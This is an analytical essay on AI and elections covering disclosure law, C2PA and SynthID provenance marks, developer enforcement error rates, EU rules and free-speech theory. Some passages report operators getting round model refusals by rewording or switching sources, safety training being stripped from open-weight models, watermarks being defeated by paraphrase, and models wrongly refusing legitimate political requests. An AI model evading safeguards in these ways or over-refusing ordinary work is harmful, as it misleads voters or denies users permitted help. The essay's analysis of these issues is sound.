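Businesses have less protection when they advertise. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, told injured women in a newspaper advertisement that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the decision, a state may require a seller to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. States can meet this test much more easily than exacting scrutiny, but the Court wrote it for commercial advertising, which does not include campaign advertisements.

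All these cases concerned people disclosing facts about their own speech. In 2018, after Russian operatives had used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law requiring websites to disclose facts about other people's political ads. Sites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors had to publish, within 48 hours, who had bought each ad and for how much. They also had to keep records for state inspectors, including a description of the audience. Newspapers sued and won a preliminary injunction, which the Fourth Circuit upheld in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019).

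Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a campaign will accept disclosure because it wants to win, but a newspaper mainly wants revenue and can stop taking political advertisements if they cost more to carry than others. Google had already stopped accepting political advertisements in Maryland. The law also did not cover unpaid posts, which the Russian operatives had mainly used. It therefore failed even exacting scrutiny. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that supported Maryland, had argued that sellers of advertising deserved no more protection than other people subject to campaign disclosure rules. The judges limited their ruling to the news publishers that had sued, so it does not settle what a state may require of Facebook.

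### Which rule would cover an AI label

The answer probably depends on who has to attach the label.

A state has its best chance of defending an AI label requirement for paid advertisements by campaigns and political committees, which already carry a sponsor's name. It could argue that "this video contains AI-generated footage" is one more fact that helps voters judge an advertisement. A committee could reply that a sponsor line identifies the speaker, while an AI label identifies only a tool, such as the software that added pride flags to the photographs in Dan Bartel's mailers. The outcome could depend on whether the court applied exacting or strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court has not decided which applies.

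For an individual posting at home, the closest precedents are *McIntyre*, which protected unsigned leaflets, and *NIFLA*. A state would have to justify requiring a label that alters a private person's political message, and the label's size alone can be enough to defeat the law, as happened in California.

Courts might apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test to a duty on developers to mark images, because a company that sells an image generator is engaged in commerce and the fact that its software made an image is a fact about its own product. But the image is also the user's speech, and a developer that faced penalties for unmarked political images might refuse to make them, much as Google stopped accepting state and local election ads in Maryland.

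None of this limits the labels a developer can require in its own terms. The precedents are still useful to a developer because they show that a label takes up space in the message, reduces the speaker's control over it and, in some cases, makes intermediaries less willing to carry it.

### Signed files and hidden watermarks

Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, described AI images as "all but impossible to discern from genuine ones". Software may still be able to identify them from provenance data, a record of how a file was made that travels with it. OpenAI uses two kinds of provenance data.

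One is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes software companies, camera manufacturers and online platforms. It works in four steps:

1. The software that makes an image writes a record saying which tool produced it and what edits followed.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts the hash in the record.
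3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks that the signature belongs to a trusted company, recalculates the hash and compares the two.

If somebody changes the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match. Deleting the record or taking a screenshot produces a copy with no record, like most ordinary photographs. C2PA is therefore better at confirming that a file is genuine than at detecting a forgery. RTÉ could sign its real bulletins, and a newsroom could check a suspicious clip against them, but a voter scrolling through Facebook would not normally check.

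The other kind is a watermark called SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. For images, one neural network makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice, and a second network learns to detect them. The second network is also trained on cropped, compressed and recoloured copies, so it can usually still find the pattern after ordinary editing. Its result is a level of confidence, because the pattern weakens as the image changes. A watermark holds much less information than a signed record, so OpenAI describes the two as complementary.

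SynthID watermarks text by changing how a model chooses words. In a simplified version, the model randomly draws two likely candidates for the next word. A secret key, combined with the preceding few words, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the model uses the candidate with the higher score. In ordinary text the scores average about 0.5. In watermarked text, if the two candidates are always different, at least one scores 1 three times out of four, so the average rises to about 0.75. Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores to check for the watermark.

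Ordinary text would almost never average more than 0.65 over 200 words by luck, so an average near 0.75 is strong evidence of a watermark. A ten-word slogan is too short to test reliably. About one in eighteen ordinary slogans of that length would have eight or more high scores by luck, so a detector that flagged every slogan with that result would often be wrong. The method also fails when the model has only one sensible choice, as in "Polls close at 8 p.m.", because both candidate words will be the same. Rewriting a passage in one's own words removes the watermark.

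OpenAI also has a public tool that checks an image for its own SynthID mark and for C2PA data. A positive result is informative, but a negative one could mean that the image is a real photograph, that another company's model made it, or that somebody damaged the mark. If a campaign uploads a fake image of its candidate taking a bribe, made with another company's software, and the tool finds nothing, the campaign has learned very little. Its opponent may still present the result as proof that the image is real.

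Provenance data can also threaten anonymous speech. If a file recorded the account that made it, an official could trace a critical poster to its author. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's marking rules require marks to record how content was made, not who made it. That would protect someone like McIntyre while still showing viewers how a fake was made.

### Images that look artificial

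On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced a third approach. When a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, its tools now produce a cartoon instead of a photorealistic picture. For example, a request for a photograph of poll workers throwing ballots into a skip would produce a cartoon of the scene. OpenAI said this reduces the risk that people will mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for "illustrations and social commentary".

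A visibly artificial style shows throughout the picture, so nobody can crop the disclosure out, and viewers do not need a detector or small print to recognize it. It also restores the visible distortion that satire loses when software makes images realistic. A user can still make a drawing that accuses poll workers of cheating, but the drawing will not look like proof.

Turning a picture into a cartoon instead of refusing the request also reduces the harm when a filter makes a mistake. An election lawyer who wants a picture for a training manual can probably still use a cartoon. The harm is greater for a film-maker who needs a realistic scene for a drama about a stolen election.

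The technique works only against lies that depend on an image looking like a photograph. Douglass Mackey's vote-by-text images would have been just as misleading with a drawing of a voter. OpenAI's ban on election interference and demobilization therefore still applies to cartoons. The announcement also doesn't cover every realistic political image. A picture of a senator taking money in a car park need not depict election interference or discourage anyone from voting, so OpenAI would have to rely on its rule about likenesses to stop it. A user could also ask another company's model to make the cartoon look like a photograph.

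### What labels do to the people who read them

A label could help by informing people that a message is synthetic or by making the message less persuasive. In the best-designed experiment on political text, labels informed people but did not make the messages less persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

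On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but they changed their minds about as much as the people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The data are therefore consistent with a label that cuts persuasion by a point or two, but not with one that cuts it in half. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to a message with an AI label than to the same message with a human label.

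Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) described an experiment where people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when the label credited an AI system instead of a public health agency. Where researchers matched messages to readers' personalities, disclosure had hardly any effect. Comparisons with a human label may exaggerate the effect of an AI label, because most political posts don't say who or what wrote them. The comparison with an unlabelled group in the 2025 experiment is a better guide to what a labelling law would change.

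These results give little reason for reassurance or worry about deepfakes. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad as its facts and reasoning, so a reader can sensibly ignore who wrote it. But a video of a candidate taking a bribe is persuasive because it seems to be a recording, so a viewer who believes the label should disregard the video. Experiments on text cannot show whether viewers do so or keep a vague bad impression of the candidate.

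Labelling some items can also change how people see the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate, which they called the "implied truth effect". AI labels could do the same, especially if honest campaigns use them and forgers do not. Viewers used to seeing "AI GENERATED" on advertisements might take its absence from the Connolly bulletin as a sign that the bulletin was real.

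Labels may also hurt candidates who comply. In an experiment with invented candidates, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University found that AI disclaimers made voters think worse of the candidate who ran the advertisement. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or written by a person. A candidate who uses software to translate her own speech could therefore lose support for disclosing it, while a rival who hides a worse use of AI loses nothing unless caught. A developer that wants users to disclose their use of AI must also make it difficult to hide.

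A short label also gives viewers too little information. The "AI GENERATED" label on the Schumer video was accurate, but viewers could not learn from it that the quotation was real and the grin was invented. The fake Josh Shapiro in Stacy Garrity's advertisement told viewers that AI had created it, but this did not make clear that the real Shapiro had never confessed to anything. A label reading "Governor Shapiro did not say this" would have been more useful, though few campaigns would volunteer it.

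### What European law requires

The European Union has imposed the kind of general duty that American states have struggled to defend. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides that duty between developers and users.

The EU requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. It postponed only this part of its labelling duties in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave developers until 2 December to comply for systems already on sale before 2 August. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not cover spell-checking, cropping or minor colour correction. The Commission also excludes tools that help disabled people communicate by turning their own words into speech without altering the meaning. Jennifer Wexton's clone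 of her earlier voice would probably be exempt.

Under the EU AI Act, people who use AI professionally must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough. The rule would normally cover a campaign or a consultant, but not a voter who makes a fake for private amusement. The European Commission has proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026).

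The EU's test for a deepfake is stricter on satirists than the American test for parody. The D.C. Circuit asked what a reasonable reader of *Esquire* would have believed. The Commission tells publishers to consider their whole foreseeable audience, including children, elderly people and others who are easier to fool, and says that misleading those groups may be enough to make a work a deepfake. The publisher's intention does not matter. Publishers do not have to anticipate strangers reposting the work beyond its expected audience, so a comedian who published the pension clip only for subscribers would have a better case than one who put it on a public page.

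Publishers of evident satire have a lighter duty. They must still disclose, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's example is an image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. If viewers might be unsure whether a piece is satire, the ordinary duty applies, so deadpan parody gets the least relief. A cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event needs no label, and neither does an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, because nobody would mistake it for a real event. OpenAI's cartoons of ballot fraud would probably escape the duty for the same reason.

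AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, a political party must label automatically written articles about the budget unless an editor checks the facts and the party takes responsibility for the articles.

If Congress copied the EU's deepfake duty, the law would avoid one objection that helped defeat AB 2839, because the duty covers footballers and company bosses as well as candidates. The law would still compel speech. Judges would probably ask why a comedian must disclose anything about a joke that his own audience understands. The EU's answer is that some less knowledgeable viewer might be fooled, but the court in *Farah* rejected that argument.

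A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. It covers political advertisements whether or not AI made them. Each must be labelled as a political advertisement and name its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, as listed in Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*. The label must also mention the related election and any targeting, and say where to find further details. Publishers must upload each online advertisement and this information to a public database within 72 hours, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

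That resembles the duty that Maryland could not impose on newspapers, and the reaction was similar. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, and the civil-liberties group Liberties was soon monitoring how well they and TikTok enforced their own bans in Hungary. The Connolly bulletin appeared eleven days after the regulation came into force, but its rules on sponsors do little to stop an anonymous forger who posts a video for free.

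### Where each method fails

| | Visible label | C2PA record | SynthID watermark | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices it | Anyone who looks | People whose software checks | People with the right detector | Anyone who looks |
| Somebody crops the image | May disappear | No longer matches, or disappears | Usually survives | Survives |
| Somebody reposts a screenshot | Survives if it is in the frame | Disappears | Usually survives | Survives |
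| Somebody uses an open-weight model | The user can leave it off | The user can leave it off | The user can often remove the step that adds it | The user can ask for a photograph |
| The work is deadpan parody | Gives away the joke | No effect | No effect | Gives away the joke |

Visible labels and obviously artificial images tell viewers immediately that content isn't real, which warns them but also spoils deadpan jokes. Hidden marks don't spoil the joke, but they help voters only if a platform reads them and shows a notice, and that notice can spoil the joke too. OpenAI has offered to work with social media companies on using the marks to decide which civic content to recommend. If a platform demoted everything with a mark, an honest campaign's AI-translated speech would reach fewer people than an unmarked forgery.

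Open-weight models are a gap in all four, and Storm-1516 would have good reason to use one. Labels and marks are therefore most useful for tracing careless users and helping honest people prove what they made, and least useful against organised deceivers.

People can also use watermarks to discredit genuine footage. Suppose a voter films a candidate insulting a disabled heckler. The candidate's supporters could run the clip through an AI tool that sharpens the picture, post the copy, and claim that its new watermark proves AI faked the whole scene. A detector would correctly detect the use of AI, but that wouldn't show whether the insult happened. A signed record that listed the edit would help, as long as the voter had kept the original. A notice that distinguished "edited with AI" from "generated with AI" would help more people, because they would see it without having to look for the original.

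## Enforcing a line: what a developer can see and how often it errs

A watermark can show that a company's software made or altered a file, but not whether the user broke the company's rules. The developer has to judge that from the user's requests, the model's replies, the account's history and whatever its staff can find on the public internet.

### One request, step by step

A user might ask a model for a short news report saying that a county clerk has closed three polling places a week before an election. The same request, word for word, could come from a reporter who has just left the clerk's office, a teacher preparing a lesson on hoaxes, or someone who wants voters in three neighbourhoods to stay at home.

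The model responds first, as it was trained to. It has the request and the earlier conversation, and if it can search the web it may be able to check the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both use information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. If the official list still shows all three polling places, the report is probably false, or the news is too recent for the list. But the teacher's report is false too, so checking the facts does not show whether the user wants to deceive anyone. The model can ask what the report is for, but a hoaxer can claim to be a teacher.

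A classifier may also score the text for signs of a violation, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. Lowering that threshold catches more hoaxers but also flags more teachers.

If the account attracts attention, investigators can look at its history. Reports of closed polling places in forty counties look very different from a term's worth of lesson plans. They can also search the web for the finished report, which may show them for the first time who its audience was. But they cannot see what happened to the text after the user copied it. For example, the teacher might have labelled it "classroom example", and a pupil could easily have deleted the label.

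Google combines automated detection with human review and notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict a person's use of its AI products or their whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. OpenAI says it restricts or terminates access.

The last step is an appeal, which Google offers through a link in its notice. The teacher can now send the lesson plan, which neither the model nor the classifier had. But the appeal is for people whose accounts Google has restricted, so it does not help someone whose request the model refused. A campaign that wins its appeal after polling day has also lost the weeks when it needed the account.

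### What Anthropic's tests can show

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of its models on 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, which works out at one mistake. Anthropic does not say whether Sonnet wrote something harmful or refused a legitimate request.

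Three hundred legitimate prompts are too few to show that wrongful refusals are very rare. A model that wrongly refused one legitimate request in a thousand would have a 74 per cent chance of answering all 300, and a model that refused one in a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance. A perfect score therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 legitimate prompts and no errors.

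The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Anthropic based its prompts on how people actually talk to Claude about elections, but a request for misinformation is easy to tell from a request for civic resources. The disputed cases lie between them, like the deadpan clip of a senator promising to cut pensions, or the advertisement that truthfully counts eleven procedural votes. A model could score 100 per cent on the clear cases and still handle the disputed ones badly.

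Models do less well when the deception unfolds over several messages. Anthropic tests this by simulating influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In these tests, a pretend operator tries to build such a campaign step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94 per cent of the time. Each step can look harmless, as when the operator asks for a biography of a nurse, then for her views on hospital funding, then for profiles of thirty more nurses.

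A persistent operator can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of getting past Opus, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 46 per cent of the time. At Sonnet's 10 per cent, the figure would be 65 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic adds monitoring once it has released a model. But operators do keep trying after a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator building a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several requests, including one involving a fabricated dossier that it identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on building.

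### Twenty violations in a million conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 0.002 per cent (20 per million) of all American conversations on its consumer app, not just those about elections, broke its election rules. The analysis covered 250,000 conversations from one week, a figure that The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) also gives. The estimate is therefore based on about five violations. With a count that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 47 per million.

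The figure also leaves out people who reach Claude through other software, as some large operations do. The Malaysian operator, for example, built its dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The count can include only violations that are recognisable from the conversation, so it misses most cases with a hidden sponsor.

Taken at face value, 0.002 per cent means 20 violations in a million conversations. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other conversations would flag 19 violations and about 1,000 innocent conversations. It would be right about 99.9 per cent of conversations, but only about one flag in 54 would be correct. Anthropic's update gives no error rates for its classifiers, so the rates used here are assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes with them.

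| Innocent conversations wrongly flagged | Violations caught | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 19 | About 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 19 | About 10 | 66% |

Catching more violations barely makes the flags more reliable. If a classifier caught all 20 and still flagged 0.1 per cent of the other conversations, about one in 51 of its flags would be correct, because innocent conversations outnumber violations by 50,000 to one.

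These mistakes would fall more heavily on people discussing elections, because a filter for election misuse will rarely flag conversations about unrelated topics. In Anthropic's sample, about 5,100 conversations in a million were about elections or voting. If all 1,000 false flags fell on those, the filter would flag roughly one in five innocent conversations about elections, despite an overall error rate of one in a thousand.

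The burden would also be heaviest when voters most needed help. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude's app on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in October's sample. If the filter still flagged one innocent election conversation in five, it would produce 10,000 false flags per million conversations that day. Most people in these election conversations wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

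A second check makes the results much more accurate. If human reviewers read all 1,019 flagged conversations, confirmed 95 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the innocent conversations, they would end up with 18 real violations and 10 false ones. More than a third of the people they warned would still have done nothing wrong. The true result would probably be worse, because reviewers read the same text as the classifier and would misread some of the same jokes.

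A company should therefore act on weak evidence only when a mistake does the user little harm. A thousand false flags do almost no harm if each one leads the model to add a link to official voting information. But if the company used the same classifier to close every flagged account, it would punish about 53 innocent people for every guilty one.

### Wrongful refusals and political bias

User complaints, like those that led Anthropic to drop its blanket ban on campaigning, are a poor measure of wrongful refusals because many people will give up when a model refuses their request. A better measure would be for outsiders to give each model a large set of ordinary political requests, including satire and harsh criticism, and count the refusals. The public evidence for 2026 comes largely from the companies themselves and mainly concerns bias.

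Anthropic scores its models on whether they treat views from across the political spectrum equally. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score poorly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96. Anthropic has published its method and data, so others can repeat the test. But the scores do not show which side the failures favoured. If they all disadvantaged one party, its supporters would have good reason to complain despite the high score.

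Conservatives had been accusing AI companies of bias against their views well before the midterms. Bernard observed that OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a refusal to discuss a political topic as a sign of bias, and reasonably questioned why. A model that refuses jokes about every candidate is too strict but not partisan. Refusals become evidence of bias when they affect one side more than the other.

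Outsiders could test for that by sending a model the same requests with the parties swapped, such as a mocking poem about a Republican governor and then one about a Democrat. Researchers would need about 3,800 requests for each party to reliably detect a difference between refusal rates of 3 per cent and 2 per cent. Dozens of examples on social media can't show whether a model treats the parties differently.

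A classifier with the same error rate for both parties would still affect them unequally. Republicans had sponsored four-fifths of the AI-made political ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted, so a filter that wrongly blocked 2 per cent of each party's ads would block about four Republican ads for every Democratic one. To defend that result, a developer would have to publish error rates for each party. In April 2026 Anthropic was working with three outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

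### Image tools that still make election fakes

Other independent testers looked for the opposite error, harmful requests that succeed. In its 2024 tests, the Center for Countering Digital Hate obtained fakes including Joe Biden sick in a hospital bed and a box of ballots in a dumpster, according to Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

Two years later the problem remained. The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found a real improvement in safety at only one company. Because the same tests were repeated, these results show change more reliably than a comparison with the 2024 figures would. That October, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant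 des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. OpenAI's practice of turning scenes of election interference into cartoons would not catch many such images.

Chatbots did better with written claims. Ahmed reported that they consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is genuine may therefore get no useful answer, even from the product that made it.

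Images are harder to police partly because the false claim is often in the caption. Election-security researchers got several chatbots to produce photorealistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Such an image could illustrate a training leaflet on ballot fraud, but it becomes deceptive when someone posts it with the name of a real town. By then the developer can no longer see how it is being used.

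Testers can learn little from the refusal rate alone in tests like these. A tool that refused every request for a picture of a ballot would pass them all, but it would be useless to election officials who need pictures for their leaflets. Testers would learn more if they also sent each tool a matching set of legitimate requests and published both error rates.

### Rules that leave traces

In its best-documented successes, Anthropic did not have to decide whether a political claim was true. In one case, it traced a network of about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. It sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it supported whichever side was paying.

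Anthropic could connect the sites without judging any of these articles. The operators had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted them on shared infrastructure. The prompts specified the same rigid format and exact lengths. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the articles.

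No single trace proves that a network is deceptive. An honest chain of local newspapers also keeps its sites on one server and publishes the same report everywhere at once, but it does not have invented reporters or hundreds of fake readers. Investigators therefore need several kinds of evidence, and the network must be large enough to leave them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise defines covert influence operations as those that conceal the true identity or intentions of the people behind them. An operation that made only accurate statements would still qualify if it hid either. The company had banned a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel.

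Other rules need evidence that is harder to get.

| What the rule forbids | Evidence that would settle a case | Where a developer might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of fake accounts or outlets | Shared hosting, matching dates, repeated text, invented staff | Its own records and the public internet |
| Invented quotations and endorsements | A request for words that a real person never said | Often the request itself |
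| False voting information | The official date, place or method | A database such as Democracy Works |
| Hidden sponsors | A payment or a contract | Usually a tip from outside |
| Misleading claims about a candidate | The full record, and a judgement about what the claim leaves out | Rarely anywhere, in the time available |

Voting information is the only subject on which a developer can enforce a rule about truth as a conversation happens, because officials have already published the answers.

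Hidden sponsors are harder to find, as a case in the Central African Republic shows. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write scripts for a local radio station, telling it to include pro-Russian and anti-French points. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and Anthropic would not have found the sponsor from the scripts alone. Anthropic investigated after a tip from the group All Eyes on Wagner and connected the user to a Russian influence organisation.

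Investigations are also slow. The sites in the LKM network dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's report describes operations it disrupted from December onwards. Most of the articles had drawn little response from real readers, so the delay did limited harm. The same delay would make this method useless in a case like the Connolly bulletin, a single video that one account posted three days before a vote.

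### Vague terms and action on suspicion

Vague wording makes all of these errors more likely. A company typically trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden. Reviewers will nearly always agree about a request for forty fake residents, but they will often disagree about whether an accurate but selective attack on a senator is "misleading", and the classifier will learn from their inconsistent labels. Better engineering cannot bring the error rate on such borderline requests down to one in a thousand, because there is no agreed answer to measure errors against.

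Conflicting rules have a similar effect. Bernard noted that OpenAI's formal ban on political campaigning is broader than its statement about the midterms. A reviewer who worked from the formal ban would flag a candidate's speech that the statement allows, and a cautious campaign volunteer who had read only the ban might never ask for help with one.

Courts can strike down a law that ordinary people cannot understand, but users of a private service have no such remedy, so their protection depends on how much evidence the company requires before it acts. Google says it notifies users when it has confirmed a violation, whereas Anthropic's current policy lets it restrict an account on suspicion alone.

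Whether suspicion is a fair basis for acting against an account depends on the evidence behind it. On the assumptions above, an account flagged once by a classifier is almost certainly innocent, but the same can't be said of one that supplies seventy websites with articles by imaginary reporters. Waiting for certainty in the second case would only give the network time to publish more. A company could reasonably slow down or review an account after one flag and reserve bans for a pattern that a person has examined. It should also tell the user which rule is at issue, because otherwise the user has to guess what to address in an appeal.

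### Where banned users go

A person who loses an account can switch to an open-weight model. It is hard to count how many do, because the developer can't see what runs on a user's own computer. The results for the laptop-sized model in the 2025 persuasion experiments suggest that people who want short political text lose little by switching.

Anthropic's tests suggest how much safeguards matter. Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the company tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without a person prompting each step. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. An open-weight model of similar ability would complete roughly as many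 tasks for a deceiver once somebody had removed its training to refuse.

Some users stay after a refusal. The Malaysian operator softened its wording. The user in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and switched to anonymous sources when Claude refused. Such users apparently found a commercial model worth some inconvenience, so refusals still changed what they produced.

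Displacement does change the balance between strict and lenient filters. A professional deceiver blocked by a strict filter has a reason to learn to use another model, while a volunteer who wants help with an honest leaflet is more likely to give up or write it herself. As open-weight models improve, stricter filters on ordinary political text will stop fewer deceivers but still obstruct about as many volunteers.

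Investigations lose less of their value when a network's operators change models, because its websites and social media accounts stay the same. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's fake outlets with their matching X accounts, along with an identifier that ties the network to one hosting account. X and the hosting company could use those details to remove the network, whichever model it uses.

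## What standard a private, worldwide rule should meet

If an AI company's filter blocks a volunteer's honest leaflet, she has no constitutional claim against the company, but she may still think its rule is bad. Writers who compare AI developers to newspaper editors think the company owes her nothing. Others compare developers to telephone companies and think they should refuse only what the law could punish. Human-rights researchers would hold developers to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations treaty that protects free expression.

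A few companies make the models behind most chatbots and writing tools, so one company's refusals affect many people. But a user can usually take a refused request to a competitor or to an open-weight model.

### The developer as an editor

Barthold argues in *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that a company expresses itself when it selects training data, decides how a model should behave and designs its guardrails. He considers these choices at least as expressive as a newspaper editor's. On that view, a developer that helped only one party's candidates would be within its rights, as a party newspaper is. His best argument is that the government would otherwise decide, and conservatives and liberals can both imagine a government run by their opponents dictating what chatbots may say about politics.

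The small number of developers does not weaken this argument in court. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), defenders of a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply argued that it was needed because a few owners had come to control the press. The Supreme Court took the concern seriously but still struck down the law.

Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that people who have a right to read Chinese propaganda also have a right to read a chatbot's answers. But that right restrains only the government, so it cannot help the volunteer with the leaflet.

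The comparison with editors is weakest when users don't know whose model they are using. People who buy a partisan newspaper usually know its politics and can buy another. A charity may offer a writing assistant without telling users which company's model it runs on, so they can't avoid a company whose rules they object to.

### Whether a model's output is speech

Barthold was writing partly against a ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She accepted that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech (quoted by AEI). *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that she tied this refusal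 to the early stage of the case and did not offer it as a holding. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The mother's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who means to communicate something. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited an appeals court case in which the judges doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free-speech rights. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology replied in a brief that a chatbot's words can reflect the choices of the people who built it and use it. They warned that without free-speech protection for those words, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

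A Georgia court took a different approach in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, which did not require a theory of whether software can speak. She ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact.

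The uncertainty over whether AI output is speech matters less for campaign material than for private chats. Software generated the voice in Christopher Kohls's mock Harris advertisement, but the California court still treated the video as protected speech because a person had chosen to publish it. It is harder to say whether a state could dictate how a chatbot answers voters' questions about the governor. The state would have a much better chance of defending such a rule if the chatbot's output is not speech.

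Lawsuits can also change what models write, even without a new statute. The Free Speech Center cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and predicts that developers facing broad liability will restrict their models. Some refusals that look like editorial choices may therefore come from a company's fear of being sued.

### The developer as a telephone company

Telephone companies must connect lawful calls whatever the callers' politics. In a 2021 concurrence in a case about Donald Trump's Twitter account, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that legislatures might treat large online platforms similarly. He argued that the question is whether users have comparable alternatives, since a traveller can also avoid a toll bridge by swimming across the river.

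The argument is weaker for political text than for social networks by Thomas's own test, because a leaflet drafted with another company's model reaches the same voters, while someone who leaves a network loses its audience. The argument is stronger for people who rely on a tool their employer chose.

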